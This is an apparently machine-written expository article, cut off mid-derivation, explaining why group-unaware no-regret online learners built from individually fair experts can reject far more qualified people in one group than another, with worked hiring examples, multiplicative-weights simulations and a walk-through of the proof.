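# How an online learner that ignores group membership can miss far more qualified people in one group than in another

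## What does an online learner promise, and what does it mean for it to be fair?

An online learner is a machine-learning algorithm that makes predictions one at a time and receives the correct answer only after each one. A standard kind combines advice from several predictors and is guaranteed, over a long run, to make at most slightly more errors than the best of them. In *On preserving non-discrimination when combining expert advice*, Blum, Gunasekar and colleagues (2018) proved that such a learner, if it ignores group membership, can reject a far larger share of the qualified people in one group than in another. The difference between the two shares can get arbitrarily close to 3/8, even when every predictor treats the groups alike and the groups have the same size and the same proportion of qualified people.

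### Counting mistakes group by group

A firm might screen job applicants one at a time, using software to predict whether each is qualified (a positive label) or unqualified (a negative label). Turning down a qualified applicant is a false negative, and letting an unqualified one through is a false positive. A group's false negative rate (FNR) is the share of its qualified applicants whom the software turns down, and its false positive rate (FPR) is the share of its unqualified applicants whom the software lets through.

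Suppose 200 people apply from each of two groups, A and B, and half of each group is qualified. The software turns down 30 of the 100 qualified people in A but only 10 of the 100 in B. It accepts 10 of the unqualified people in A and 30 of those in B. So the false negative rates (FNRs) are 30% for A and 10% for B, and the false positive rates (FPRs) are 10% and 30%. But the overall error rate is the same for both groups, at 40 mistakes in 200 predictions, or 20%.

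Whether this software is fair depends on the measure. Hardt, Price and Srebro (2016), in *Equality of Opportunity in Supervised Learning*, introduced equalized odds, which requires the FNR and the FPR to be equal across groups. They also proposed a weaker condition, equality of opportunity, which requires only equal FNRs. They singled out the FNR because the positive label often marks people with a claim to the benefit. For example, people who would pay back a loan should have an equal chance of getting one. The screening software fails both conditions. It meets a third, equalized error rates, which Blum and colleagues proposed as a measure that the right kind of learner can preserve. This condition requires only that the share of wrong predictions, counting false negatives and false positives together, be equal across groups.

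The 2018 proof uses only the FNR, which is enough to rule out equalized odds as well, since a learner with unequal FNRs violates it.

### Prediction with expert advice

The learner's guarantee belongs to a setting called prediction with expert advice. An expert here is any fixed predictor whose advice the learner may follow, and it need not be a person. For the firm it could be a rule for scoring résumés, a test with a pass mark, or a rule that rejects everybody. There are $d$ experts and $T$ rounds, with one applicant per round. Round $t$ goes like this:

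1. An applicant from group $g(t)$ arrives.
2. The learner picks a probability $p_f^t$ for each expert $f$, which is the chance that it follows that expert's advice on this applicant. The probabilities add up to one.
3. The applicant's true label $y(t)$ appears.
4. Each expert incurs a loss $\ell_f^t$ between 0 and 1, and the learner incurs the weighted average $\sum_f p_f^t \ell_f^t$.

The loss is the probability of a wrong prediction. If an expert predicts "qualified" with probability $\hat y$, its loss is $1-\hat y$ on a qualified applicant and $\hat y$ on an unqualified one. The loss therefore weights false negatives and false positives equally.

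After every round, the protocol gives the learner the losses of all the experts, including those whose advice it did not follow. A real firm usually has less information, because it seldom finds out how a rejected applicant would have done. This difference makes a negative result stronger, since a learner that fails with more information would also fail with less.

The protocol also makes the learner's task hard by assuming nothing about how the labels come about. An imagined adversary who knows the learner's algorithm chooses them, either without reacting to what happens along the way (an oblivious adversary) or in response to it (an adaptive one). This model is sensible even when nobody is acting in bad faith, because it is a way to prove results about every possible sequence. Blum and colleagues give ordinary reasons for wanting such results. Whether borrowers repay depends on the state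 of the economy and on recent events, and a loan made today can affect whether the borrower, or people around the borrower, can repay later ones.

### Regret and multiplicative weights

Since an adversary can make every expert perform badly, a promise of few errors is out of the question. The promise is relative. The learner's regret is its total loss minus the total loss of the best single expert in hindsight:

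$$\mathrm{Reg}_T=\sum_{t=1}^{T}\sum_f p_f^t\,\ell_f^t-\min_{f}\sum_{t=1}^{T}\ell_f^t .$$

A no-regret learner is one whose regret, divided by $T$, goes to zero on every sequence. The 2018 proof needs only a weaker property. The $\varepsilon$-approximate regret against an expert $f$ gives the learner some multiplicative slack:

$$\mathrm{ApxReg}_{\varepsilon,T}(f)=\sum_{t=1}^{T}\sum_{j} p_j^t\,\ell_j^t-(1+\varepsilon)\sum_{t=1}^{T}\ell_f^t .$$

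With $\varepsilon=0.1$ and an expert that makes 2,500 errors, the learner can make 2,750 before its approximate regret rises above zero. Both quantities are totals over all applicants. Neither formula uses group membership, so they do not directly limit how the errors are divided between A and B.

How can a learner keep up with the best expert when nobody knows until the end which one that is? A plain majority vote won't do, because the majority of experts may be wrong every single time. The usual answer is multiplicative weights, a method that, as Arora, Hazan and Kale (2012), in *The Multiplicative Weights Update Method*, recount, researchers in machine learning, optimization and game theory discovered over and over again. Every expert starts with weight 1. The learner follows experts in proportion to their weights, and after each round it shrinks each weight according to the expert's loss:

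$$p_f^t=\frac{w_f^t}{\sum_j w_j^t},\qquad w_f^{t+1}=w_f^t\,(1-\eta)^{\ell_f^t}.$$

The number $\eta$ is the learning rate. (Arora and colleagues multiply by $1-\eta\ell_f^t$ instead, which comes to the same thing when losses are 0 or 1.)

Suppose there are two experts and $\eta=0.1$. After ten applicants, the first expert has made two errors and the second six. Their weights are $0.9^2=0.81$ and $0.9^6\approx0.53$, so the learner follows the first with probability about 60%. If both keep making errors at those rates, they will have made 20 and 60 errors after 100 applicants, and the probability will be about 98.5%. The algorithm keeps only each expert's total loss so far, so ten errors on qualified people from A leave an expert with the same weight as ten errors on unqualified people from B.

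The guarantee has a short proof, which tracks the sum of all the weights. That sum starts at $d$. In each round it falls by at least a factor of $1-\eta$ times the learner's loss in that round, so a learner with a large total loss $\hat L$ ends up with a small sum, at most $d\,e^{-\eta\hat L}$. But the sum can't be smaller than the weight of any one expert, and an expert with total loss $L_f$ still has weight $(1-\eta)^{L_f}$. Putting the two together and taking logarithms gives, for $\eta$ up to 1/2,

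$$\hat L\le(1+\eta)\,L_f+\frac{\ln d}{\eta}\qquad\text{for every expert } f.$$

Setting $\eta=\varepsilon$ turns this into the standard bound on approximate regret, $\ln(d)/\varepsilon$, which does not grow with $T$ at all. For ordinary regret, note that $L_f$ is at most $T$ and choose $\eta=\sqrt{\ln(d)/T}$. The regret is then at most $2\sqrt{T\ln d}$. With two experts and 10,000 applicants that is about 167 errors beyond those of the better expert, or 1.7 per hundred applicants. With a million applicants it is about 1,665, or 0.17 per hundred. No algorithm can improve on the order $\sqrt{T\log d}$ in the worst case, as Mourtada and Gaïffas (2018), in *On the optimality of the Hedge algorithm in the stochastic regime*, point out. (Hedge is another name for multiplicative weights with an exponential update.)

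The proof makes no assumption about the sequence of events. This is the method's main attraction, and it is also why the fairness question is worth asking, because people use such guarantees when the cases may change over time.

### Fair experts and fair learners

A group-unaware learner decides which expert to follow without using the group membership of any current or past applicant. In hiring, the law may require this, since it often bars employers from actively using group identity.

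A well-known objection to ignoring protected attributes has little force here. Hardt and colleagues call the practice "fairness through unawareness" and consider it ineffective because other features can stand in for the missing one; a postcode, for example, may reveal a good deal about ethnicity. But this learner chooses among experts on the basis of past rounds, without using applicants' features, and the experts have already passed a demanding test.

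The test is fairness in isolation. Write $S_g$ for the rounds in which a qualified member of group $g$ arrives. An expert's FNR in that group is its average loss over those rounds,

$$\mathrm{FNR}_f(g)=\frac{1}{|S_g|}\sum_{t\in S_g}\ell_f^t ,$$

and the expert is fair in isolation, with respect to the FNR, if this number is the same for every group on every sequence. The same definition works for the FPR or the error rate, with the appropriate rounds in place of $S_g$.

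Fairness on every sequence is a demanding requirement, and the experts that meet it in the 2018 proofs are very crude. The always-negative expert, $h_n$, rejects everyone, so its FNR is 100% and its FPR is zero in both groups. The always-positive expert, $h_p$, has an FNR of zero and an FPR of 100% in both. The unbiased expert, $h_u$, errs with the same probability $\beta$, slightly above 1/4, on every person, regardless of group or label. All three satisfy equalized odds, even though $h_n$ and $h_p$ are useless for screening, so meeting that criterion does not show that an expert predicts well.

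For the learner the corresponding notion is fairness in composition. Its FNR in a group is the average of its own loss, $\sum_f p_f^t\ell_f^t$, over the rounds in $S_g$. The learner is $\alpha$-fair in composition if, whenever all its experts are fair in isolation,

$$\bigl|\,\mathbb E[\mathrm{FNR}_{\text{learner}}(A)]-\mathbb E[\mathrm{FNR}_{\text{learner}}(B)]\,\bigr|\le\alpha$$

for every adversary that sends enough qualified people from each group, meaning a number that grows in proportion to $T$. With $\alpha=0.05$ the two rates may differ by five percentage points. The definition looks at the whole run and at expected values, so a few unlucky decisions early on don't count against the learner, and neither does a group with only a handful of members.

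Blum and colleagues assume experts this fair, though no firm has them, because the assumption removes every other source of unfairness. If a gap still appears, it must come from how the learner combines the experts.

### Fair parts in an unfair whole

Fair components can produce an unfair system even without learning. Suppose the firm requires applicants to pass two tests. Each test passes half of the qualified people in each group, so each test on its own has an FNR of 50% in both groups and shows no disparity. In group A, every qualified person who passes one test also passes the other, so half of the qualified people get through and the FNR of the whole procedure is 50%. In group B, the results of the two tests are independent, so only a quarter of the qualified people get through and the FNR is 75%.

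*Fairness Under Composition* (Dwork and Ilvento, 2018) works out when this happens. Let $p$ and $p'$ be one person's chances of passing the first and second tests, where the two results are independently random. The groups need equal averages of the product $p\,p'$, as well as equal averages of $p$ and of $p'$. In the example, half of the qualified people in A have $p=p'=1$ and the other half have $p=p'=0$, so the average product is 1/2. In B everyone can have $p=p'=1/2$, which gives an average product of 1/4.

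Dwork and Ilvento give a numerical example in which equally qualified people apply twice and need only one acceptance, as with college admissions. In one group everybody has a 75% chance each time. In the other, half are certain to get in and half have a 50% chance, which also averages 75%. After two attempts, 93.75% of the first group have a place, against 87.5% of the second. If people need two acceptances instead, the second group does better, with 62.5% against 56.25%. Dwork and Ilvento are a little wary of reading too much into this example. Under the one-acceptance rule, repeated attempts don't widen the gap between any two people's chances, and they regard the fairness violation as partly a technicality of group measures. They worry more about one process interfering with another, as when a household-goods advertiser outbids an employer for the attention of women, who then never see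 the job advertisement.

Fairness at each stage does sometimes carry through to the whole process. Bower, Kitchen and colleagues (2017), in *Fair Pipelines*, studied hiring in two stages, an interview and then a job offer. They found that equality of opportunity survives if both stages are fair to the people qualified for the job, and if the second stage is fair among those who passed the first. The two tests above break the second requirement, because of the qualified people who pass the first test, everyone in A passes the second and only half in B do. The first requirement can also fail. An applicant may be well suited to a job but have a poor résumé because nobody explained how to write one, and an interview stage that is fair to people with good résumés doesn't protect that applicant. Dwork, Ilvento and Jagadeesan (2020), in *Individual Fairness in Pipelines*, considered a stricter standard,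 that similar individuals get similar treatment, and found that a pipeline with just two stages can be arbitrarily unfair. *Statistical and Structural Approaches to Algorithmic Fairness* (2026) cites this finding in arguing that an analysis of bias has to cover the whole system.

The learner's situation is different because it follows one expert, drawn at random, for each applicant, so no applicant has to satisfy two. If the probabilities never changed, the learner's FNR in each group would be the same weighted average of the experts' FNRs. It would therefore be equal across groups, since each expert's FNR is equal across groups by assumption. Dwork and Ilvento recommend a similar method for choosing which of several advertisers gets a slot: fix the probabilities in advance, draw one advertiser, and run that advertiser's fair classifier.

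But a learner has to change its probabilities over time, and this can create a difference between groups overall even when there is none within any period. For example, the firm might follow $h_n$ in the first week and reject everyone, when 99 people from A and one from B apply, then follow $h_p$ in the second week and accept everyone, when one person from A and 99 from B apply. Both groups are treated the same within each week, but over the two weeks the firm accepts 1% of A and 99% of B. If all 200 applicants were qualified, the FNRs are 99% for A and 1% for B. *Towards Responsible AI* (2025) proves more generally that two periods, each with equal acceptance rates across groups, can have a difference in acceptance rates arbitrarily close to 100 percentage points when combined.

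### The easy case

None of this is a problem when applicants arrive independently from one fixed distribution. The learner soon identifies the best expert and then follows it almost all the time. That expert is fair in isolation, so the learner is fair too. Blum and colleagues call the task trivial in this setting and say it takes on the order of $\log d$ rounds.

That figure treats the difference in quality between experts as a constant. Mourtada and Gaïffas show how the result depends on it. Let $\Delta$ be the gap in expected loss between the best expert and the next best. The weights concentrate on the best expert after roughly $\log(d)/\Delta^2$ rounds. With at least three experts and a learning rate that declines over time, the expected regret never exceeds $(4\log d+25)/\Delta$, regardless of the length of the run. For ten experts and a gap of 0.1, that is about 342 more errors than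 the best expert makes. Each round spent on an inferior expert adds at least 0.1 to the expected regret, so the learner can give inferior experts the equivalent of at most 3,421 rounds, about a third of one percent of a run of a million applicants.

When the distribution is fixed, a group-unaware learner has equal expected FNRs on both groups, even if it never settles on an expert. The qualified people in A and B are spread through the run in the same way, with some arriving early, while the learner is still following poor advice, and others later, when the advice has improved. On average, the learner therefore applies the same mixture of experts to both groups. If the distribution is not fixed, the qualified people in A may arrive while the learner has good reason to follow $h_n$, and most of those in B may arrive only after it has stopped.

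## How does the gap arise, round by round?

Blum and colleagues proved their theorem with a sequence in which this happens. It has two experts and a single change, halfway through the run.

### The two-phase stream

Suppose the firm sees $T=16{,}000$ applicants, each equally likely to come from A or B. The learner chooses between $h_n$, which rejects everyone, and $h_u$, which errs on each applicant with probability $\beta$. For now, let $\beta=1/4$, although the proof needs a slightly larger value.

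In the first half of the run, half of A's applicants are qualified and none of B's are. In the second half nothing changes for A, but now all of B's applicants are qualified. The expected counts are:

| Rounds | A, qualified | A, unqualified | B, qualified | B, unqualified |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 to 8,000 | 2,000 | 2,000 | 0 | 4,000 |
| 8,001 to 16,000 | 2,000 | 2,000 | 4,000 | 0 |
| Whole run | 4,000 | 4,000 | 4,000 | 4,000 |

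The bottom row is perfectly balanced. The only difficulty is that the distribution of applicants changes once, between the two halves. Within each half, applicants come independently from one fixed distribution, so either half alone would be the easy case.

In the first half one applicant in four is qualified, so $h_n$ is wrong a quarter of the time, exactly as often as $h_u$. In the second half three in four are qualified, and $h_n$ is wrong three quarters of the time. Setting $\beta$ a little above 1/4 breaks the tie in the first half, in favour of $h_n$. A learner that goes by past performance will then follow $h_n$ at first and move to $h_u$ some time after the change. (Blum and colleagues prove that every group-unaware no-regret learner has to do roughly this.)

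An idealized learner follows $h_n$ for exactly 8,000 rounds and $h_u$ for the rest. It turns down all 2,000 qualified people from A who apply in the first half. In the second half it turns down a quarter of the other 2,000, or 500. So A's FNR is 2,500 out of 4,000, or 62.5%. B's qualified people all apply in the second half, when the learner turns down a quarter of them, so B's FNR is 1,000 out of 4,000, or 25%. The gap is 37.5 percentage points, which is the 3/8 in the theorem.

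This learner meets the usual standard because its regret is zero. Its loss is 2,000 in each half, or 4,000 in all, which equals the loss of $h_u$ over the whole run and is half that of $h_n$. But 3,000 of those 4,000 errors fall on A. The FPR is also higher for A, at 12.5% against zero for B, because B's unqualified people all applied while the learner was rejecting everyone.

### Where the 3/8 comes from

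As in the two-week hiring example, the learner treats both groups the same at any given time. The gap comes entirely from when people apply. A short identity that follows from the published construction makes this exact.

Let $s_g$ be the share of group $g$'s qualified people who apply in the first half. Let $m_1$ and $m_2$ be the learner's miss rates in the two halves, meaning the average probability that it turns down a qualified applicant. Within each half the distribution is fixed, so the same miss rate applies to both groups. Each group's FNR is then a weighted average of the same two numbers:

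$$\mathrm{FNR}(g)=s_g\,m_1+(1-s_g)\,m_2 .$$

Subtracting one group's FNR from the other's gives

$$\mathrm{FNR}(A)-\mathrm{FNR}(B)=(s_A-s_B)(m_1-m_2).$$

Half of A's qualified people apply in the first half, while all of B's apply in the second. The miss rate falls from 1 in the first half to 1/4 in the second, so A's overall miss rate exceeds B's by $(1/2-0)(1-1/4)=3/8$.

This is a special case of a method from demography that Kitagawa published in 1955. The method splits a difference between two weighted averages into a part due to the weights and a part due to the values. Riffe, Tursun-zade and Trias Llimós (2024), in *Arriaga meets Kitagawa. Life expectancy decomposition with population subgroups*, use it to compare the life expectancy of Spanish men and women at age 35. Part of the difference arises because a larger share of the women have a higher education, and the rest because women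 outlive men at every level of education. Here the halves of the run take the place of the education levels, and the part due to the values is zero.

The gap is a product, so it disappears if either factor is zero. The first factor is zero if the labels stay in the same order but are divided evenly between the groups, so that a quarter of each group is qualified in the first half and three quarters in the second. Because a group-unaware learner ignores group membership, it makes the same decisions as before and rejects the same 3,500 of the 8,000 qualified people, but both groups now have an FNR of 43.75%. In the two-phase stream, 2,500 of those rejections are in A and 1,000 are in B.

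The second factor is zero if the miss rate never changes, as when the firm follows a single expert throughout. Asiaee and Aryan (2026), in *Fairness Under Group-Conditional Prior Probability Shift*, prove a general version of this for fixed classifiers. In their example, a hospital predicts disease risk with a model trained on data from 2019. By 2023 the disease has become much more common in one demographic group and no more common in another. If the model satisfied equalized odds in 2019, it still does, provided that the sick people and the healthy people in each group each present the same features as before. The change in the share of people who are sick doesn't affect the FNR, because the FNR is an average over sick people only.

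B goes through a shift of this kind in the two-phase stream. A fixed rule would still have equal FNRs for the two groups, but the learner doesn't, because it responds to the shift by changing how it treats everybody. Half of A's qualified people have already been classified by the time that treatment improves.

The order of the two halves also matters. Suppose the same 16,000 people apply, but with the halves swapped so that B's qualified people come first. The shares $s_A$ and $s_B$ still differ by 1/2. But after 8,000 rounds $h_n$ has made about 6,000 errors and $h_u$ only 2,000, and $h_n$ does not catch up in the remaining 8,000. A no-regret learner would follow $h_u$ almost from the start and never switch, and both groups' FNRs would be about 25%. So the gap arises only if the groups' qualified people apply at different times and the early rounds favour an expert that later does badly.

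### Multiplicative weights on the same stream

No real algorithm switches at the very moment the labels change. To find out what multiplicative weights does, take $\beta=0.3$ and $\eta=0.05$, and replace every random loss by its expected value. Then $h_u$ loses 0.3 in every round, while $h_n$ loses 0.25 per round in the first half and 0.75 in the second. With two experts, only the difference between their total losses affects the probabilities:

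$$p_u=\frac{1}{1+0.95^{-D}},\qquad D=L_u-L_n .$$

Here $D$ is the lead of $h_n$ over $h_u$, which grows by 0.05 per round in the first half. The learner starts out following each with equal probability, but the probability of following $h_u$ falls to 7% after 1,000 rounds and 0.6% after 2,000. In expectation, the learner follows $h_u$ in about 270 of the first half's 8,000 rounds. By the end of that half, $h_n$ leads by 400 and the probability of following $h_u$ is roughly one in 800 million.

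Then B's applicants become qualified and $h_u$ starts to gain 0.45 per round. It needs $400/0.45\approx 890$ rounds to draw level, and for most of that time the learner goes on rejecting practically everyone. When the switch does come it is quick, with the probability of following $h_n$ dropping from 90% to 10% in about 190 rounds. (With random labels the date would vary from run to run, with a standard deviation of about 90 rounds.)

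The delay is a known weakness of methods like this one. *Learning with Random Learning Rates* (2018) discusses it as the "catch-up phenomenon" in Bayesian model averaging, which reweights models in much the same way. A model may be the best for current data and still go unused because its early errors lowered its weight.

Over the whole run, the learner turns down about 2,709 of A's qualified people (1,953 in the first half and 756 in the second) and 1,511 of B's. The FNRs are 67.7% for A and 37.8% for B, a gap of about 30 points. The identity gives the same gap, since the miss rate falls from 97.6% in the first half to 37.8% in the second, and half of that drop is 29.9 points.

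The learner's total loss is about 4,814, against 4,800 for $h_u$, so its regret over 16,000 rounds is about 14, well below the general bound of 254. In the first half the learner makes 386 fewer errors than $h_u$ because it follows $h_n$, and in the second half it makes 400 more. Guzmán, Mehta and Mortazavi (2021) point out in *Best-Case Lower Bounds in Online Learning*, crediting earlier work by Gofer and Mansour, that the regret of this kind of algorithm is never negative when the learning rate is constant. The learner must therefore lose its early lead over $h_u$ by the time $h_u$ is the better expert overall.

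Two stricter measures do reflect the delay. Wang, Zhao and Zhou (2026) compare them in *On the Relation Between Interval Regret and Dynamic Regret*, and call ordinary regret inadequate for guiding the design of algorithms for changing environments. Interval regret applies the ordinary definition to every stretch of the run, and for the second half it is 400. Dynamic regret compares the learner with a benchmark that may change over time. Switching from $h_n$ to $h_u$ at exactly the right time would produce 4,400 errors, 414 fewer than the learner makes.

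The learner's delay in switching makes the gap smaller. While the learner is catching up, it rejects qualified people from both groups, and B has twice as many of them per round, so the delay adds about 156 rejections for A and 311 for B. With an instant switch, A's FNR would have been about 64% and B's 30%, a gap of 34 points.

The same thing happens with a standard remedy for the delay. In Jun and Ohn (2026), *Adaptive Bayesian Online Learning via Expert Aggregation*, the algorithm can take a small fraction of the total weight after each round and redistribute it equally among the experts. This "fixed-share" step keeps every weight above zero, so an expert that has done badly can recover after a change. Suppose the fraction is 1/16,000, with everything else as before. The probability of following $h_u$ then never drops below about 1.2% in the first half, and the learner switches about 190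 rounds after the change. Its total loss falls to about 4,507, nearly 300 below that of $h_u$. Both groups' FNRs fall, to about 64% for A and 32% for B, but B's falls more, so the gap widens to about 33 points.

Learning more slowly narrows the gap. The textbook learning rate for two experts and 16,000 rounds, $\sqrt{\ln(2)/T}$, is about 0.0066. At that rate the learner never puts as much probability on $h_n$, and the probabilities it gives $h_u$ over the first half sum to about 1,890. The gap is then about 23 percentage points, which is still large but well below 3/8 (37.5 points), and the regret is about 105.

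### The gap while the run is under way

All these figures describe the end of the run. The gap up to an earlier round can be very different, as the trace with $\beta=0.3$ and $\eta=0.05$ shows. In the first half, B's FNR is undefined because nobody from B is qualified. The table below gives the rates after the change, each computed from the start of the run. Its last two rows show what would happen if the second phase continued past round 16,000.

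| Rounds since the change | FNR so far, A | FNR so far, B | Gap (points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 500 | 97.8% | 100.0% | −2.2 |
| 1,000 | 97.0% | 92.0% | 5.0 |
| 2,000 | 90.3% | 61.1% | 29.2 |
| 3,800 | 81.1% | 46.4% | 34.7 |
| 8,000 (end of run) | 67.7% | 37.8% | 29.9 |
| 16,000 | 55.1% | 33.9% | 21.2 |
| 40,000 | 42.6% | 31.6% | 11.0 |

At first B is slightly worse off than A, because a few of A's people were accepted in the opening rounds, when the learner was still undecided. The gap widens only after the learner has begun to treat both groups better. It peaks at about 35 points, roughly 3,800 rounds after the change, and then shrinks.

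From about 1,100 rounds after the change onward, the learner turns down 30% of the qualified newcomers in each group. What keeps the two rates apart is a fixed stock of old rejections in excess of that 30%, about 1,508 for A and 311 for B. After $s$ rounds of the second phase, A has had $2{,}000+s/4$ qualified applicants and B has had $s/2$, so the gap is

$$\frac{1{,}508}{2{,}000+s/4}-\frac{311}{s/2}.$$

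B's stock is small and new applicants dilute it quickly, so B's rate drops first and the gap grows. Later, B's rate has little left to fall while A's is still falling, so the gap narrows. If the second phase continued forever, the gap would shrink to zero. The people turned down in the first half would be no better off, but they would make up a smaller share of the total.

This doesn't conflict with the theorem, in which the change always comes at the halfway point. In a longer run of that kind, the first half produces more rejections and gives $h_n$ a bigger lead, so the delay remains about a ninth of the second half. With $\beta=0.3$, the gap therefore settles at about 31 points as $T$ grows. The regret stays at about 14 however long the run, so average regret goes to zero.

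The gap gets close to 37.5 points only when the run is long and $\beta$ is close to 1/4. With $\beta=0.26$, the gap is about 36 points after a million rounds but only about 30 after 16,000. The latter is no larger than the gap with $\beta=0.3$, because the learner needs many rounds to act on a difference of one error per hundred applicants.

Since the figure depends so much on the stopping point, one might prefer to look at the whole curve. Guzmán and colleagues argue for comparing the groups' error rates after every round, because otherwise an expert could appear fair even if all its mistakes on one group came in the first half. They concede that requiring exact equality after every round may be too strict, and suggest allowing approximate equality instead.

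The two-phase stream is an extreme case, since no real group goes from wholly unqualified to wholly qualified at once. A milder change produces a smaller gap in the same way. Suppose a quarter of B's applicants are qualified in the first half and three quarters in the second, while A stays at one half throughout. Let $\beta$ be 0.4, so that $h_n$ again does slightly better in the first half, and keep $\eta$ at 0.05. Multiplicative weights then takes about 890 rounds to switch, as before. Overall, it turns down 71% of the qualified people in A and 59% of those in B.

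## Why can the learner not avoid the gap?

On the two-phase stream, the firm could avoid the gap by following $h_u$ for every applicant. It would also have zero regret, since $h_u$ is the better expert over the whole run. But nobody can know that until the second half has begun, and a learner whose guarantee must hold for every sequence has to allow for a different second half.

### The theorem

Blum and colleagues proved the following. For every $\alpha<3/8$ there is an $\varepsilon>0$ such that any group-unaware learner with

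$$\mathbb E\bigl[\mathrm{ApxReg}_{\varepsilon,T}(f)\bigr]=o(T)\qquad\text{for every expert } f$$

is $\alpha$-unfair in composition with respect to the FNR, which means that the two groups' expected FNRs can differ by more than $\alpha$. The notation $o(T)$ stands for a quantity that grows more slowly than $T$, so the approximate regret per applicant goes to zero. The result holds even for perfectly balanced sequences and an oblivious adversary, who settles in advance how to generate the labels.

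The proof starts with a chosen gap size, then supplies an $\varepsilon$ and a stream that produces a gap of that size. For a gap of 30 percentage points, the published proof needs an $\varepsilon$ of about 0.000005. A no-regret learner meets the condition for every $\varepsilon$, because approximate regret is never larger than ordinary regret. So for such a learner, some stream brings the gap as close to 37.5 points as one likes, if the run is long enough.

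### Two possible second halves

Suppose again that the firm follows $h_u$ throughout, and take $\beta=1/4$ for the moment. After the first half, both experts have made about $T/8$ errors. The totals at the end depend on who applies next:

| Second half | Errors of $h_n$ | Errors of $h_u$ |
|---|---|---|
| As in the two-phase stream | $T/2$ | $T/4$ |
| Everyone is unqualified | $T/8$ | $T/4$ |

In the second case, the firm makes twice as many errors as $h_n$. Its regret is $T/8$, or one extra error for every eight applicants, however long the run. So a learner that always follows $h_u$ lacks the guarantee, even though it does well on the stream that actually occurs.

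The first half looks the same in both cases, so the learner cannot tell from it what comes next. It therefore behaves the same way during the first half of both.

A cleverer plan would be to follow $h_u$ in the first half and drop it only if the applicants in the second half turned out to be unqualified. With $\beta$ exactly 1/4, this would work, because the learner would have almost no regret in either case, and on the two-phase stream both groups would have an FNR of 25%. To rule this plan out, the proof sets $\beta=1/4+\sqrt\varepsilon$, which makes $h_u$ slightly worse than $h_n$ in the first half. Each round spent on $h_u$ then adds $\sqrt\varepsilon$ to the learner's expected loss compared with $h_n$. If everyone in the second half is unqualified, $h_n$ makes no more errors, so the learner can never make up that loss.

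Blum and colleagues' adversary chooses between two cases. If the learner's expected use of $h_u$ in the first half is more than $\sqrt\varepsilon\,T$ rounds, every applicant in the second half is unqualified. Otherwise, the second half is the same as in the two-phase stream. The adversary can choose the case without watching the learner, because anyone who knows the algorithm can work out the expectation beforehand. The expected use of $h_u$ never exceeds this threshold for a learner with the guarantee, so the second case always applies. The same two-phase stream therefore works against every learner with the guarantee.

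### The proof

Let $U$ be the expected number of first-half rounds in which the learner follows $h_u$, and let $N$ be the expected number of second-half rounds in which it follows $h_n$. The proof shows that both are small, then converts them into FNRs.

**The first half.** Following $h_n$ costs 1/4 per round in expectation and following $h_u$ costs $1/4+\sqrt\varepsilon$. The learner's expected loss is therefore $T/8+\sqrt\varepsilon\,U$, against $T/8$ for $h_n$. Now let everyone in the second half be unqualified, so that $h_n$ loses nothing more. If $U$ were above $\sqrt\varepsilon\,T$, the learner's approximate regret against $h_n$ would be at least

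$$\frac T8+\sqrt\varepsilon\,U-(1+\varepsilon)\frac T8\;>\;\varepsilon T-\frac{\varepsilon T}{8}=\frac{7\varepsilon}{8}\,T .$$

That grows in proportion to $T$, which the guarantee rules out. Hence $U\le\sqrt\varepsilon\,T$.

**The second half.** Now take the two-phase stream itself, where $h_n$ is wrong three quarters of the time in the second half. The learner can't have lost less than $T/8$ in the first half, so its total expected loss is at least

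$$\frac T8+\frac{\beta T}{2}+N\Bigl(\frac34-\beta\Bigr).$$

We now compare the learner with $h_u$, which loses $\beta T=T/4+\sqrt\varepsilon\,T$. For $\varepsilon$ below 1/16, the bracket is larger than 1/4, so if $N$ were above $16\sqrt\varepsilon\,T$, the learner would lose more than $T/4+4\sqrt\varepsilon\,T$. The guarantee allows it to lose at most $(1+\varepsilon)\beta T$ plus an amount that becomes negligible relative to $T$, and $(1+\varepsilon)\beta T$ is at most $T/4+3\sqrt\varepsilon\,T$. So $N\le16\sqrt\varepsilon\,T$.

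Because the learner ignores groups, half of the second-half rounds in which it follows $h_n$ involve people from B. These are at most $8\sqrt\varepsilon\,T$ people, all qualified. B has $T/4$ qualified people in total, so the learner follows $h_n$ for at most a $32\sqrt\varepsilon$ share of them. It follows $h_u$ for the rest, and $h_u$ rejects a share $\beta$ of those. The FNR of B is therefore at most $\beta+32\sqrt\varepsilon=1/4+33\sqrt\varepsilon$.

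**The FNR of A.** Half of A's qualified people apply in the first half, and the learner follows $h_u$ for at most $\sqrt\varepsilon\,T/4$ of them. Suppose, in A's favour, that it follows $h_u$ for every one of the $T/8$ who apply later. Then $h_u$ decides for a share of at most $1/2+\sqrt\varepsilon$ of A's qualified people, and $h_n$ rejects all the others. This gives

$$\mathrm{FNR}(A)\;\ge\;1-(1-\beta)\Bigl(\frac12+\sqrt\varepsilon\Bigr)\;\ge\;\frac58-\sqrt\varepsilon .$$

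These two steps use the expected number of qualified people in place of the actual number. In the full proof, Blum and colleagues account for the difference with a Chernoff bound, which limits the probability that a sum of independent random variables is far from its mean. With a million applicants, for example, the chance that B has over 1.5% fewer qualified people than expected is at most one in a trillion. The correction shrinks to zero as $T$ grows.

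Subtracting one bound from the other leaves a gap of at least $3/8-34\sqrt\varepsilon$. The paper prints a plus sign in front of the $34\sqrt\varepsilon$, which must be a mistake because it would put the lower bound above the largest possible gap. On this stream, the gap is half the drop in the miss rate from the first half to the second. The miss rate can't start above 1 or end below $\beta$, so the gap can't exceed $(1-\beta)/2$, which is $3/8-\sqrt\varepsilon/2$. The mistake doesn't affect the theorem, since the bound tends to 3/8 as $\varepsilon$ shrinks with either sign.

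### How loose are the constants?

The bound $3/8-34\sqrt\varepsilon$ is positive only when $\varepsilon$ is below $(3/272)^2$, or about 0.00012. At that value, a learner may make, in the long run, about 12 more errors than the best expert for every 100,000 the expert makes. Multiplicative weights with a fixed learning rate of 0.01 has a guarantee only for $\varepsilon=0.01$ and above, so the published bound does not establish a gap for it.

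The construction itself is much stronger than this. The proof rounds generously at several points, and redoing it without the rounding gives a better bound on the same stream. In terms of $U$ and $N$, the gap is exactly

$$(1-\beta)\left(\frac12-\frac{U+N}{T}\right),$$

apart from the vanishing corrections. In the first half, the extra cost $\sqrt\varepsilon\,U$ can't exceed the slack $\varepsilon T/8$, so $U$ is at most $\sqrt\varepsilon\,T/8$, an eighth of the published figure. In the second half the condition is

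$$N\Bigl(\frac12-\sqrt\varepsilon\Bigr)\le\Bigl(\frac{\sqrt\varepsilon}{2}+\frac{\varepsilon}{4}+\varepsilon\sqrt\varepsilon\Bigr)T-\sqrt\varepsilon\,U ,$$

which for small $\varepsilon$ limits $N$ to about $\sqrt\varepsilon\,T$ instead of $16\sqrt\varepsilon\,T$. The gap is smallest when the learner uses both allowances in full:

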